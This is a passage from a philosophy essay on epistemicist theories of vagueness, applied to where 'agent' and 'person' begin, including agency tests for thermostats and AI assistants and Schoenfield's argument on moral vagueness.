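She could also give up the fixed margin, which was only an idealisation. *Can Vagueness Cut Out At Any Order?* gives a good reason to do so, which is that "definitely" is itself vague. Its exact standard could easily have been slightly different, and the margin may change from one possible cutoff to another. Suppose the margin shrinks steadily from 20 when the cutoff is 500 to 15 when it is 520. Then knowing that one knows starts at 535, not 540. If the margin keeps shrinking, the thresholds might never get past stage 600, in which case the three-year-old would be definitely a person at every level. But then there would be a first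 stage that was definitely a person at every level, and the epistemicist would have to explain why nobody can find it.

The size of the margin also affects whether higher-order vagueness ever stops. Williamson argued in 1999 that a sentence with second-order vagueness has vagueness of every order. His argument assumes that closeness is symmetrical, so that if the cutoff is 500 and could easily have been 520, then a cutoff of 520 could easily have been 500. This is true with a fixed margin. With the shrinking margin, a cutoff of 520 could easily have been anything from 505 to 535, but not 500. His argument therefore fails for the shrinking margin, and the question remains open.

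### Does a change of meaning explain the ignorance?

Vecsey has a more basic objection. He sees little point in calling a lucky guess about a borderline case true when nobody could establish, even in principle, that it is. He concludes that no judgements about borderline cases are true, so Williamson's distinction between judging truly and knowing has no use there. He says this doesn't depend on any general view about whether there can be truths we can't discover, but his argument seems to need one. If someone had guessed the number of hairs on Caesar's head the morning he died, nobody could ever establish that she was right, but she might have been.

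In *Epistemicism about vagueness and meta-linguistic safety*, Magidor and Kearns (2008) grant for most of their paper that vague words have sharp cutoffs, but attack the explanation of why we can't know them. They argue against its principle that you know something only if the words in which you hold the belief couldn't easily have expressed something false that you would still have believed.

They argue that this principle wouldn't make the cutoffs unknowable even if it were correct. Other critics have also thought that the principle could be true and epistemicism false. Suppose Ruth's opinions follow the community's use, so that if the cutoff had been 503, she would have said 503. Then her words couldn't easily have been false, and the principle gives us no reason to deny that she knows. So Williamson also needs the claim that nobody's judgement follows use so closely. Dorr raises a similar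 doubt about colours. He asks whether it is plausible that nothing available to us could make us believe that chartreuse is yellow without also making us believe something false in the nearby situations. For "person" it does seem plausible, since a slight change in how strangers in another city talk probably wouldn't change Ruth's opinion about stage 500.

Magidor and Kearns's main objection is that the principle is false, because someone can violate it and still have knowledge. The following might be such a case. Suppose you see that a baby called Ann is asleep. In the next room, her parents consider swapping her name with her twin's and decide not to. If they had swapped the names, you would still have said "Ann is asleep", but it would have been false, because the twin is awake. Most people would say that you know that Ann is asleep, and that the conversation in the next room is irrelevant.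 An epistemicist might answer that, even after a swap, "Ann" in your thoughts would still have referred to the baby in front of you. But if what you mean by a name can stay the same while public use changes, perhaps what Ruth means by "person" can too.

An epistemicist could try to do without the principle. Ruth might restate her guess as the claim that the English word "person" first applies at stage 500. This claim is not a necessary truth. The word could easily have first applied at stage 503, and Ruth would still have believed that it first applied at 500, so by the ordinary safety condition she doesn't know the claim. But if she knew that stage 500 was the first person, she could easily work out that the word "person" first applies there. So she doesn't know that stage 500 is the first person.

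This argument assumes that Ruth can always extend her knowledge by drawing obvious conclusions. Magidor thinks that epistemicists should reject a similar principle about definiteness, that whatever definitely follows from definite truths is itself definite. She argues that it is definite which height "tall" refers to, although nobody knows which, and that somebody of exactly that height is still a borderline case of being tall. Williamson disagrees, because he thinks that "refers" is plastic as well. The argument about Ruth would also show that you don't know that Ann is asleep if her parents nearly changed her name, since you then couldn't know that the name "Ann" belongs to a sleeping baby.

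### Mistakes made by the same method

Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, looks for counterexamples closer to the tree example. She argues that margins for error fail where the quantity we are judging is the same in all close situations. Suppose that a machine always puts exactly 1,204 sweets into a jar and couldn't easily have put in any other number. You look at the jar, get a feeling that it contains 1,204, and believe it. Your belief couldn't easily have been false, but your knowledge of the number of sweets is as inexact as your knowledge of the number of leaves.

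Williamson's treatment of the man with the theorem suggests a reply. You could easily have had a feeling that there were 1,205, and so reached a different, false belief in the same way. So we should ask whether a person's *method* could easily have led her to a false belief, even if her actual belief could not have been false.

Williamson gives a reply of this kind to a puzzle from Yli-Vakkuri (2016), in *Epistemicism and modality*. Take a complete and precise description of how people actually use "person", and consider the sentence "if people use the word in that way, then stage 510 is a person". Nobody can know this, because it is as doubtful as stage 510 itself. But it couldn't easily have been false. In situations where people use the word in that way, it has its actual meaning, and stage 510 is a person. In all other situations the "if" part is false, and in standard logic this makes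 the whole sentence true. So plasticity can't be the whole explanation. Williamson accepts this. He answers that someone who believed the sentence would, if use had been slightly different, have believed a similar sentence containing a description of *that* use, and some of these similar sentences are false. (Whether anybody could know the description and work out the cutoff from it is a question for a later section.)

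Yli-Vakkuri also discusses a dilemma from the philosopher Michael Caie. When we imagine a situation in which use is slightly different, and ask whether a sentence would have been true, we have to decide which facts to check it against. If we check it against the facts of the imagined situation, a precise description of how people actually use "person" counts as not definite, because use is different there, even though the description isn't vague. If we check it against the actual facts, "the word 'person' first applies at stage 500" counts as definite, which Williamson denies. The choice makes no difference for plain sentences about embryos, since the embryo is the same in both situations, but a theory of vagueness has to cover the other sentences too. In 2016, Yli-Vakkuri thought that this challenge and those from Hawthorne, Magidor and Kearns had gone unanswered, and he described his own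 paper as only a start.

The appeal to method also makes plasticity less important. If all that matters is whether Ruth's method could easily have led her to a false belief, we can explain why she doesn't know without mentioning changes of meaning. She could easily have settled on 499 or 501 after looking through the same records in the same way. We still need plasticity to explain why she can't find a better method. You can walk across the field and count the leaves, which is a good method. But if the boundary of "person" depends on tiny details of how everyone talks, Ruth can do nothing with the records that corresponds to counting.

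Some epistemicists explain the ignorance differently. Sorensen holds that a borderline statement can be true although nothing makes it true, so an investigator has nothing to find. He has also criticised Williamson's use of margins for error. In *Knowledge within the margin for error* (2007), Williamson replies that Sorensen has attacked the wrong margin principles. Sorensen's theory would explain why Ruth can't improve her method, but many people will find truths of this kind harder to believe in than sharp boundaries.

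### Would a sharp boundary be unstable?

Mahtani's other objection concerns plasticity itself. Williamson claims that if vague words had sharp boundaries, we should expect not to know where the boundaries are. But this follows only if the boundaries would move whenever use changed slightly. Mahtani thinks that people who find sharp boundaries incredible would expect them, if they did exist, to be stable. This is understandable, since familiar sharp boundaries don't move when a few people speak carelessly. For tax purposes in Britain, a heavy goods vehicle is one designed to have a maximum weight of more than 3,500 kilograms, and that would remain the definition even if half the country's drivers believed the figure was 3,400.

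Williamson can reply that nobody has laid down a boundary for "person" in this way. If only people's use of the word fixes the boundary, it would be odd if changes in use never moved it. This is a fair reply to the vehicle example, but it supports only the conditional conclusion that if use alone fixes the boundary, then the boundary is unstable and nobody can know where it is. Mahtani still hopes that epistemicism can be made to work, because she thinks its rivals' problems are at least as serious.

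But use need not be the only thing that fixes a boundary. Some words seem to pick out divisions that exist whether or not anybody talks about them, and slight changes in use wouldn't move the boundaries of those words. Williamson's reason for thinking that a boundary can't be known wouldn't apply to them.

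## From thermostat to human: could "agent" have a boundary that can be discovered?

People had words for gold for thousands of years before they knew what makes a metal gold, and they sometimes mistook other things for it. Then scientists found that gold is the element whose atoms have 79 protons. If a few ancient goldsmiths had used their word for gold a little more loosely, it would still have meant the same metal, because nothing very similar to gold was an equally good candidate for its meaning. Gold has a natural boundary, which is one that lies in the things themselves and that a word could pick out whatever the details of its use. Semantic plasticity doesn't prevent us from knowing where a natural boundary is, so once somebody finds it, everyone can know it.

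Perhaps "agent" has a natural boundary, as "gold" does. A dog and a human are agents, but people disagree about whether a thermostat, a bacterium, a chess program and a software assistant are. These six differ too much from each other to form a sorites series, but we can construct one by starting with a thermostat that runs a short program and adding one line of code at a time until it becomes an assistant that answers letters and books flights. No single line seems to turn a non-agent into an agent, but epistemicists think that one does. Whether we could find out which one depends on whether "agent" has a natural boundary.

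### The smallest heap

Even "heap", the standard example of a vague word, might have a natural boundary. W. D. Hart argued in *Hat-Tricks and Heaps* (1992) that we can know how many grains a heap needs, and that the number is four. Williamson thinks that nobody can know this.

Hart's idea is that a heap is a stable structure with at least one grain resting on others. A round grain won't balance on one round grain, and it rolls off two that touch, but it will sit in the hollow between three. So the smallest heap has four grains, three at the bottom and one on top. Four grains in a row are still not a heap. If Hart is right, the false premise in the sorites argument is the one that takes us from three grains to four.

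It is not obvious that he is right. Real grains of sand aren't round, and a flat grain might rest on another flat grain, so the number seems to depend on their shape. Many people would also deny that four grains in a tiny pyramid were a heap. They might not change their minds when they heard the argument, whereas someone who learns that her ring is pyrite usually stops calling it gold.

However, Domosławski (2024), in *The omniscient speaker puzzle*, relies only on the possibility that Hart is right. If he is, then everyone wrongly took "heap of sand" to be vague before he noticed the four-grain structure. They hesitated and disagreed just as people do over "bald". So we can't be sure a word is vague just because it seems vague, although Domosławski thinks seeming vague is usually a reliable guide.

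He uses David Lewis's idea that some properties are more "eligible" than others to be what a word means, because they correspond to real divisions in the world. People usually assume that all the candidate meanings of "bald" are equally eligible. Nothing in nature favours a limit of 3,831 hairs over one of 3,832, so only our use of the word could determine which is correct. But if one candidate is much more eligible than its neighbours, small changes in use won't change the word's meaning.

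Domosławski describes a second way a word could have a stable boundary that nobody knows. Suppose the people who introduced "bald" defined it as having 1,000 hairs or fewer, and speakers after them never heard of the definition. These later speakers would hesitate over borderline cases exactly as we do, but the word would keep its original boundary, at least for a while.

So our hesitation over thermostats doesn't show that the boundary of "agent" is unknowable. But anyone who thinks we could discover it has to say what it might be.

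### A test for agents

*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) describes some of the many proposals for what counts as an agent. The biologist Michael Levin has argued that even memories can count as agents. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their textbook on artificial intelligence, start their list of agents with "simple reflex agents", which respond to what they currently perceive by following fixed rules, as a thermostat does. Harry Frankfurt emphasised reflection on one's own motives, and if agency required that, even the dog would probably not be an agent.

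Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) make one of the most precise proposals in *Discovering Agents*. Roughly, they count something as an agent if it would adapt its policy when the effects of its actions changed. A policy is the rule that connects what a system perceives with what it does. A rock that happens to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent. A firm that sets its prices to make a profit would set different ones if it learned that its customers cared more about price, so it counts as an agent.

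They illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9, and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chooses only 75% of the time, and otherwise slips to the opposite one. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%. If it chooses left, its chance is 30%. Suppose we make the ice worse, so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, and let it learn this from repeated trials. Choosing left now gives it the 70% chance, so a mouse that wants cheese will switch.

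We can use the same method to find out what the mouse wants. If we make its chance of getting cheese the same wherever it ends up, it will stop adjusting to the ice. So the mouse cares about its position only as a means to the cheese.

Under the test, a thermostat alone isn't an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, an ordinary thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold. But if the thermostat's designers had known about the change, they would have built it differently. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, the same way. The training process counts as an agent, but the policy it produces generally doesn't, because the policy no longer changes after training.

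The other cases give mixed results. If sugar became poisonous, a bacterium that swims towards it would presumably keep doing so, although over many generations natural selection would favour bacteria that avoided it. The bacterium is therefore like the thermostat, with natural selection in place of the designers. A chess program that searches through possible moves will adapt to a new rule only if somebody enters it. A software assistant that uses a language model can read a warning that the "archive" button now deletes files and stop pressing it, although its training ended months ago. So it passes the test for changes that somebody can describe to it. The dog passes for changes it can learn about by trial and error, and the human passes easily, since we can tell her.

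### Does the test find a boundary?

Once we have chosen which features of a system to measure and which changes to try, the test gives a definite answer, because it compares how the system behaves in two situations and counts any difference, however small. An experimenter could in principle run it on every program in our series and find the first one that passes.

Kenton and colleagues also prove that their procedure correctly identifies the agents in any model that meets certain assumptions. One is that agents always make the best available choice, which dogs don't. More importantly, the proof is about models in which each variable already is or isn't somebody's decision. It shows that the procedure recovers this division when it exists, not that real systems divide so neatly.

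I don't think the test gives the word "agent" a natural boundary, because much of the vagueness reappears in the phrase "would adapt". Some thermostats learn how long a room takes to warm up, and these would adapt to a weaker heater but not to one that cooled the room. We can decide that adapting to a single change is enough, but then the result depends on which changes the experimenter tries. It is also unclear what counts as letting a system know about a change. We tell a human in words and give a dog repeated trials, but if we retrain a frozen program, it is unclear whether we have informed the same system or built a new one. There are many small steps between these cases.

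Even the distinction between changing a policy and following one depends on how we describe the system. The learning thermostat seems to change its policy when it learns, but we could also say that it has always followed one complicated rule for choosing its next action from everything it has ever sensed. On that description it never adapts, and we could describe the dog the same way. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether something counts as adaptive depends on which changes in behaviour we decide to count.

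Abel and colleagues say the same about three other conditions for agency: having a boundary with the surroundings, being the source of one's actions, and having a goal. When a man uses a stick, we can treat the stick as part of him or as part of his environment. We could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, and even that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. They call a set of choices about all four conditions a "reference frame", and conclude that a thing is an agent only relative to a frame.

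Kenton and colleagues accept something similar. One of their examples is a program with two parts, an "actor" that chooses what to do and a "critic" that predicts how much reward each choice will bring. In a model that includes both parts, the test finds two agents with different goals. In a less detailed model of the same program, which is also accurate, it finds one.

This doesn't rule out a natural boundary. We can sort metals by colour, price or atomic number, but atomic number explains far more about how they behave. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they also suggest, following Daniel Dennett, that we might choose frames by how well they help us to predict and explain. If one frame did much better than all the others, it could give "agent" a natural boundary.

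The thermostat makes me doubt that there is such a frame. We should include its designers in the frame when we want to explain why it switches on at sensible temperatures, but leave them out when we want to predict what it will do after someone rewires the heater. Neither purpose seems more important.

*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) suggests looking inside a system for a mechanism that initiates its actions. It objects that approaches like that of Kenton and colleagues model agents from outside, so the answer may vary with the level of agency that an observer assumes. Such approaches also risk a regress, because if it takes an outside agent to mark off a system from its surroundings, we can ask what marks off that agent, and so on. If dogs had such an internal mechanism and thermostats had nothing like it, this would be the closest thing to Hart's four grains.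 But to settle our series, a single line of code would have to be enough to complete the mechanism.

Another approach is to stipulate a boundary. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) sets five minimum conditions for agency, including standing intent, situated perception and the ability to revise what one does after feedback. Anything that lacks one of them may react or optimise but isn't an agent "in this sense", and agency comes in degrees above the minimum. This is a reasonable way to define a technical term, but it doesn't settle where the ordinary word "agent" begins to apply, because people had been using that word for centuries before anyone wrote the definition. It is also easy to imagine borderline cases of standing intent.

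### If a soul makes the difference

"Person" may be more likely than "agent" to have a natural boundary. Many people believe that each of us has a soul. If having a soul is what gives a human being full moral status, then the first stage in our embryo series that has a soul is the first person.

Pruss (2023), in *Our sharp existence*, argues that each of us began at an exact time, and that this counts against physicalism, which he takes to be the view that a human being is nothing more than an arrangement of particles. Suppose it was vague whether you existed at stage 500, and the world had ended immediately afterwards. It would then have been vague whether you ever existed, which he thinks is impossible. But if you are only an arrangement of particles, it is vague which arrangements are enough for you to exist. He instead holds that you begin when your soul does, joined to some matter. This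 happens at an exact time, but we can't discover that time by observation.

Somebody might reply that many slightly different beings are sitting in your chair, each with its own exact beginning, and that you are one of them. Pruss answers that if none of them is special, they are all persons. A larger body has room for more of these variations, so it would contain more persons. It would follow that we ought to help large people before small ones, which is absurd.

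An epistemicist can reply more simply by rejecting Pruss's first premise. She thinks that even if you are only an arrangement of particles, you begin to exist at an exact arrangement, and nobody can know which. So the argument gives her no reason to believe in souls. The claim that matters here is only that if souls exist and make the difference, "person" has a sharp boundary that doesn't depend on how we talk.

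We would then be ignorant of this boundary in the ordinary way. Suppose the soul arrives at stage 300, and a man believes this on a hunch. He doesn't know it because he has no evidence, like someone who guesses how many hairs Caesar had. His ignorance has nothing to do with language, since the soul would still have arrived at stage 300 if everybody had used the word "person" slightly differently. "Person" would seem vague without being vague, as "heap" does if Hart is right.

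### If consciousness makes the difference

Suppose instead that a human becomes a person when it first becomes conscious. (Cats are conscious too, so anyone who holds this view needs to explain why consciousness gives full moral status to humans and not to cats.) Is there an exact moment at which consciousness begins?

Pruss gives an argument that could support this, although he uses it for a different purpose. Suppose a digital computer is conscious and its experience at some moment is M, specified in every detail. Removing one atom usually won't change what the computer is computing, so M will remain. But removing enough atoms will destroy M, so there must be one atom whose removal ends it. Pruss grants that it can be vague whether an experience is of blue or of purple, but he thinks it can't be vague whether somebody is having exactly M.

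Another experience may replace M when it ends, so a sharp end to M doesn't show that consciousness itself ends sharply. But if it is never vague whether a being is in a fully specified conscious state, and being conscious means being in at least one such state, then it is never vague whether a being is conscious. I find this argument tempting. However, someone could object that it may be vague which of the faintest states count as conscious at all. Pruss finds it implausible that a single atom should matter so much, and takes this as a reason to doubt that digital computing could produce consciousness.

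Pruss also argues from the case of a dying dog, Rover, who is in severe pain right up to his death while nothing else in the world is in pain. Suppose the moment of his death is vague, so that at some time it is vague whether he is still alive. It is then vague whether there is any severe pain. But a borderline case of severe pain is definitely a case of pain, just as a borderline case of a very tall man is definitely a tall man. So there is definitely pain, and since only Rover could be feeling it, he is definitely alive, which contradicts the supposition. Pruss concludes that the moment of death can be vague only in the epistemicist's sense.

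The comparison with height is the weak point. The principle is plausible when severe pain fades, because it becomes mild pain first. But in Rover's case the pain doesn't fade. We are unsure whether there is still a dog there to feel anything, so we have no reason to think that there is definitely some pain.

If the onset of consciousness is sharp, our ignorance of it is again ordinary ignorance, and we might have more hope of overcoming it than in the case of the soul. Researchers can study which brain activity accompanies reports of experience, then look for that activity in a fetus. They may never locate the first conscious moment, but if they fail, it won't be because of how other people use the word "person".

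### Which word fits Williamson's account better?

Williamson's explanation of our ignorance works best for a word with many similar candidate meanings, none of which stands out. I think "agent" is such a word, since its meaning seems to vary with how many kinds of adaptation we count and whether we include a thing's maker. If people became slightly more willing to call thermostats agents, it would be natural to say that the word's meaning had shifted a little and that nobody had discovered anything about thermostats. This doesn't show that "agent" has a cutoff. Two researchers who disagree about thermostats can often agree that the answer depends on what they mean by "agent", and someone who thinks there is no hidden fact will say that there is nothing more to find out.

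"Person" fits less well. If having a soul or becoming conscious makes something a person, the word has a natural boundary and we don't need Williamson's explanation. If moral status depends instead on capacities that come in degrees, "person" also has many similar candidate meanings, and his explanation could apply. But slight changes in how strangers talk would then change which embryos the word covers, and people who disagree about abortion don't think their disagreement is about anything like that.

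## Two communities that use moral words differently: does talk move the boundary of "person"?

On Williamson's account, nobody can know where "person" begins because the word is plastic, meaning that its cutoff would have been different if other people had used the word slightly differently. Few people mind this for "bald", but Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, argues that anyone who believes in objective moral truths should reject plasticity for moral words.

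Moral words seem to be vague. Dougherty (2013), in *Vague Value*, points out that you may save your friend at the expense of a few strangers but not of very many, and that no exact number seems to mark the limit. Schoenfield's main example is Darryl, who is watching his two-year-old daughter play in a city park. He may look away for one second but not for five minutes, with borderline cases in between. She then imagines a community called Liberal, whose members are just like us except that they use "permissible" slightly more freely. Suppose they say without hesitation that a parent in Darryl's position may look away for 50 seconds, and we say just as readily that he may not. If a father in Liberal says that looking away for 50 seconds is permissible, is he right?

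If "permissible" is plastic, he is right, because his word stands for a slightly different property from ours. Schoenfield calls this the shifty view. On the rigid view, slight differences in use don't change what the word stands for, so he and everyone else in Liberal are wrong.

Suppose our cutoff for "person" is stage 500, as before, and people in Liberal start calling a developing human a person about a week earlier than we do. If "person" is plastic, their cutoff might be stage 480. A doctor in Liberal who says "stage 490 is a person" is then right, and one of our doctors who says the same words is wrong. If "person" is rigid, the cutoff is stage 500 in both communities, and the doctor in Liberal is wrong too.

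### The anthropologist's folders

Schoenfield addresses her argument to moral realists, by which she means people who think that moral truths are necessary and that moral properties belong to the basic structure of the world whatever we think or say about them. A realist can't say that looking away for 50 seconds becomes permissible in Liberal because everyone there approves of it. Some duties, such as the duty not to be rude, do depend on custom, but a realist won't think that they all do. A realist can say that the Liberals' word stands for a different property, and that the father truly ascribes that property to something he ought not to do. So a realist can accept plasticity without contradicting herself, but it commits her to a strange view of how people could answer moral questions.

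Schoenfield imagines that Cheryl is pregnant and that, if she carries the pregnancy to term, she and her partner will have to skip a holiday with friends. Schoenfield assumes that this is a good enough reason for an abortion after one day but not after nine months, and that 150 days may be a borderline case. While the couple agonise over the decision, a linguistic anthropologist brings them survey data on how people in their community use the word "permissible". Cheryl and her partner are expert philosophers of language, who can work out from patterns of use what a vague word applies to. They study the data all night, establish that "permissible" applies to an abortion at 150 days, and are relieved that their moral problem is over.

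Schoenfield thinks no realist should believe that a moral problem could be settled this way. It would be a sensible way to find out whether a man with a certain number of hairs is bald, but we don't deliberate about abortion as we would about baldness.

The story works the same way for "person". A couple who wonder whether a fetus at stage 490 is a person could learn from the folders that the word first applies at stage 500, a little over three days later. They would conclude that the fetus is not a person yet. A couple in Liberal, using Liberal's folders, would conclude that an exactly similar fetus is a person.

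Other people's opinions may be evidence on a moral question if those people have good judgement, and Schoenfield doesn't deny this. But if "person" is plastic, the couple could rely on the folders even if they thought their neighbours had no moral insight, because the neighbours' way of talking helps to determine what the word means.

Schoenfield argues that not every theory has this consequence. An abortion is permissible if and only if the word "permissible" applies to it, so anyone who learned exactly what the word stands for could answer the question. But if the word is rigid, nobody can learn this from surveys alone. On Ralph Wedgwood's theory, for example, "permissible" stands for whatever property is best suited to play a certain role in practical reasoning. The couple would need moral philosophy to find out which property that is, and it is no surprise that moral philosophy helps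 with a moral question.

The strange consequence also depends on the possible shifts being small. If somebody tells a German who speaks no English that the English word "permissible" doesn't apply to a certain abortion, she learns nothing about the abortion, since for all she knows the word means "zebra". Cheryl already knows roughly what the word means, so she could learn the rest from the folders.

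Plasticity also seems to make real disagreements disappear. If we say that stage 490 isn't a person and people in Liberal say that it is, then both communities are right, and each is talking about something different. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised this problem for other theories of moral language by imagining a "moral twin earth". *Moral Vagueness as Semantic Vagueness* (Sud 2019) describes a version in which our twins apply "wrong" to slightly different acts than we do but, like us, blame people for doing what they call wrong. Intuitively, their word and ours have the same meaning. Suppose, similarly, that a doctor ends a pregnancy at stage 490. Courts in Liberal treat this as gravely as killing an adult, and courts here let her go. It is hard to believe that the two communities agree about the moral facts and merely use a word differently.

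### What the epistemicist loses if "person" is rigid

An epistemicist could respond by accepting that "person" is rigid. The word would still have a sharp cutoff, but the cutoff wouldn't move when people used the word differently, so Williamson could no longer use its movement to explain why nobody can find it. Schoenfield quotes Magidor and Kearns, who say epistemicists need such an explanation to answer the objection that if there were a cutoff, somebody could say where it is, and to distinguish vagueness from other kinds of ignorance.

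Even then, Ruth's guess would not be knowledge, because her method could easily have led her to a different answer. But someone might find a better method, perhaps through better moral theory. If nobody ever does, our ignorance might be like our ignorance of the number of stars, which isn't vague. Schoenfield therefore says that a realist who believes in sharp moral boundaries and ordinary ignorance has no theory of moral vagueness, because on the realist's view there isn't any.

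Pruss (2021), in *vagueness about moral obligation*, finds it hard to believe that an act could stop being a borderline case because we began using "permissible" slightly more liberally. For the same reason, he is inclined to think that "permissible" isn't vague even in the epistemicist's sense. This position keeps the sharp boundary and the classical logic that attract people to epistemicism. But the borderline cases of "permissible" seem just like those of "bald", and anyone who thinks only "bald" is vague has to explain the resemblance. If Hart is right about heaps, though, a word can seem vague without being so.

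### Other ways to explain the ignorance

Schoenfield considers whether an epistemicist could replace Williamson's explanation of why we can't find cutoffs. Sorensen once suggested that epistemicists don't need to explain this. His later explanation, that borderline truths have no "truthmaker" (nothing in the world makes them true), doesn't rely on plasticity.

Schoenfield thinks this doesn't extend to moral truths. She cites an argument by the philosopher Mark Jago that, on Sorensen's theory, only contingent truths, those that could have been false, can lack truthmakers because of vagueness. But moral truths, including the truth about stage 500, are plausibly necessary.

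She also objects that missing truthmakers wouldn't explain our ignorance of moral truths. Sorensen says that we know contingent truths only through causal connections with the parts of the world that make them true. Realists don't think we learn moral truths this way, just as mathematicians don't learn about numbers through causal contact with them. So the lack of a causal connection can't explain why we don't know where personhood begins. Sorensen might reply that moral reflection also has to connect to something, but he would then need to explain what it connects to when it succeeds.

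Her last objection is that Sorensen's view makes the cutoffs unknowable in principle, and many philosophers deny that there can be moral facts nobody could know. She admits that this is controversial, and it comes up again below in the discussion of rights.

The other explanation, from Magidor and Wylie Breckenridge, is that a vague word refers arbitrarily to one of its candidate meanings. Magidor and Kearns express some sympathy for it. When a mathematician says "let *n* be a natural number", perhaps *n* refers to a particular number, though nothing explains why it is that one. Similarly, "person" might refer to the property that begins at stage 500, though nothing explains why it refers to that property rather than another candidate.

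Schoenfield replies that "let *n* be a natural number" isn't vague, so arbitrary reference can't be what distinguishes vagueness. She also asks whether anyone could find out who won the lottery. If nobody could, some moral facts are again unknowable in principle. If somebody could, Cheryl might end her deliberation by learning the result, which is no better than ending it by learning the answer from the surveys. She adds that if Cheryl wanted an abortion, it is hard to see why a lottery result should motivate her not to have one.

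This last remark also raises a problem for Williamson, who holds that how people talk determines which of many candidate meanings a word has. The property that begins at stage 500 and the one that begins at stage 501 are almost exactly alike. Someone who cares deeply whether a being has the first, and not at all whether it has the second, seems to care about something that is important because of a detail of English. An epistemicist can answer that "important" and "wrong" are plastic too and shift together with "person", so people in Liberal speak truly when they say that it is gravely wrong to kill persons. This keeps the sentences true in both communities but doesn't give anyone a reason to prefer one community's concerns to the other's.

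### Does the vagueness belong to the world?

Schoenfield's argument also affects supervaluationists, who think that our use of "person" leaves its meaning partly unsettled. If slight changes in use alter which meanings are left open, then the anthropologist can help answer moral questions. If they don't, it would remain unsettled whether "permissible" applied to looking away for 40 seconds, even if everyone always agreed that doing so was impermissible. No way of speaking could then make the word precise, and Schoenfield concludes that the vagueness would come from morality itself.

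She calls such vagueness ontic, meaning that it is in things themselves and would remain for omniscient speakers of a perfect language, one with exactly the words needed to describe how things fundamentally are. She concludes that if moral realism is true and there is moral vagueness, the vagueness is ontic. For our series, this would mean that the moral facts themselves leave it unsettled whether some stages are persons. She notes that if moral vagueness is ontic, it isn't clear that the sharp thresholds people assume in moral arguments exist.

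Because she argues by elimination, she says nothing in favour of ontic vagueness, and she admits that a view she hasn't considered might escape her argument. Readers who find ontic vagueness incredible can take her argument as a reason to reject moral realism or to deny that moral vagueness exists. One way to deny moral vagueness is to adopt a moral theory with no on/off words. On such a theory, the embryo would gain moral status by degrees, and there would be no further moral question about whether it was a person.

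### Could the folders really answer the question?

Most of Schoenfield's critics focus on the anthropologist. Abasnezhad (2019), in *Moral realism and semantic accounts of moral vagueness*, argues that survey data wouldn't settle borderline cases. A competent speaker already knows how people use a word. Somebody in an ordinary community who agonises over whether a man of 195 centimetres is tall doesn't have a good grasp of "tall". So if Cheryl is competent and still can't decide, we should expect surveys to show divided opinion. If they showed that nearly everybody agreed, that would mean the case was never borderline and Cheryl didn't understand the word very well. It would also be vague how large a majority had to be to settle anything. And surveys record what people say at one time, whereas a word's meaning depends on unwritten rules that people follow over a long period.

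This is a good defence of supervaluationism, since if use leaves a case open, more data about use can't close it. Abasnezhad thinks it also rescues Williamson, because Schoenfield's objection to him relies on her objection to the shifty view, but that is more doubtful. Williamson thinks that use fixes a cutoff even where opinion is divided, and that falsehood is the default. So if the surveys showed that use was evenly balanced at stage 490, the couple could conclude that stage 490 isn't a person. Williamson would answer that nobody could read the balance off a set of surveys, but Schoenfield already grants that the inference would be extremely difficult. She finds it implausible that facts about use could answer a moral question at all, even for people clever enough to use them.

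Wen (2024), in *Towards a Realist Shifty Semantic Account of Moral Vagueness*, argues that use contributes to a word's meaning without completely determining it, just as human activity contributes to global warming without giving us control over the temperature. Wen's example is the name "Madagascar", which once referred to part of the African mainland. It came to refer to the island without anyone deciding that it should, allegedly because Marco Polo misunderstood a report from sailors. Wen thinks the reference of "permissible" can shift in a similar way, as speakers gradually associate more descriptions with the word.

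But the couple in Schoenfield's story only need to find out what their word means, and people can learn about many things they don't control. If other facts besides use help to fix the meaning of "permissible", the anthropologist can bring folders about those as well. She couldn't do this if some of those facts were moral, since no survey could supply them, but then the word would be at least partly rigid. Wen also concedes that the account may be a problem for robust realists, and suggests that they consider a minimal realism, on which saying that it is a fact that genocide is wrong is saying no more than that genocide is wrong. Someone who accepts this suggestion accepts Schoenfield's conditional and responds by giving up the kind of realism she was talking about.

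Schoenfield's most direct opponent is Hawthorne (2022), who argues in *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism* that several recent objections to epistemicism about moral vagueness fail. According to Wen, Hawthorne thinks Schoenfield assumes without justification that someone who learns from the data which property "permissible" picks out will automatically know whether a particular act has that property.

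You might learn that "gold" stands for the element with 79 protons and still not know whether your ring is gold. In the same way, Cheryl might learn from the folders that "permissible" stands for a certain property and still have to find out, by moral reflection, whether an abortion at 150 days has it. This reply is strong if the candidate meanings are properties that we can recognise only by moral reflection. It is weaker in a sorites series, where we suppose that everyone knows all the ordinary facts about each stage. If the folders showed that "person" stands for having a certain mental capacity to at least a certain degree, and the couple already knew the degree at stage 490, they would have nothing left to find out.

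Domosławski (2022) also defends an epistemicist account of how moral words get their meanings. He thinks everyone, not only epistemicists, has to reconcile the arguments for semantic plasticity with the puzzles it creates.

### A word that is vague but doesn't shift

Sud sets epistemicism aside, but his reply to Schoenfield is relevant to it. He agrees with her that the meanings of moral words don't shift with slight changes in use, but tries to show that these words can still be vague without any vagueness in the world.

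Suppose that a word refers to whatever best combines fit with our use and eligibility in Lewis's sense. "Electron" keeps its meaning when people use it carelessly, because being an electron is so much more eligible than anything similar that eligibility outweighs use. Now suppose that "wrong" is vague because several candidate meanings are equally good overall. The slightest change in use will then favour some of them and break the tie. So a theory on which eligibility merely outweighs use can explain why a word's meaning stays the same when use changes, or why the word is vague, but it has trouble explaining both.

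Sud therefore turns to a theory on which the meaning of "wrong" depends on the word's role in our reasoning, and not on which acts we call wrong. When we conclude that an act is wrong, we go on to blame the person who did it, and "wrong" stands for whatever property makes this step most rational. It doesn't stand for being disapproved of by Donald Trump, because it would be less rational to blame people on that basis. Our twins on moral twin earth blame people in the same way, so their word means the same as ours even though they apply it to different acts.

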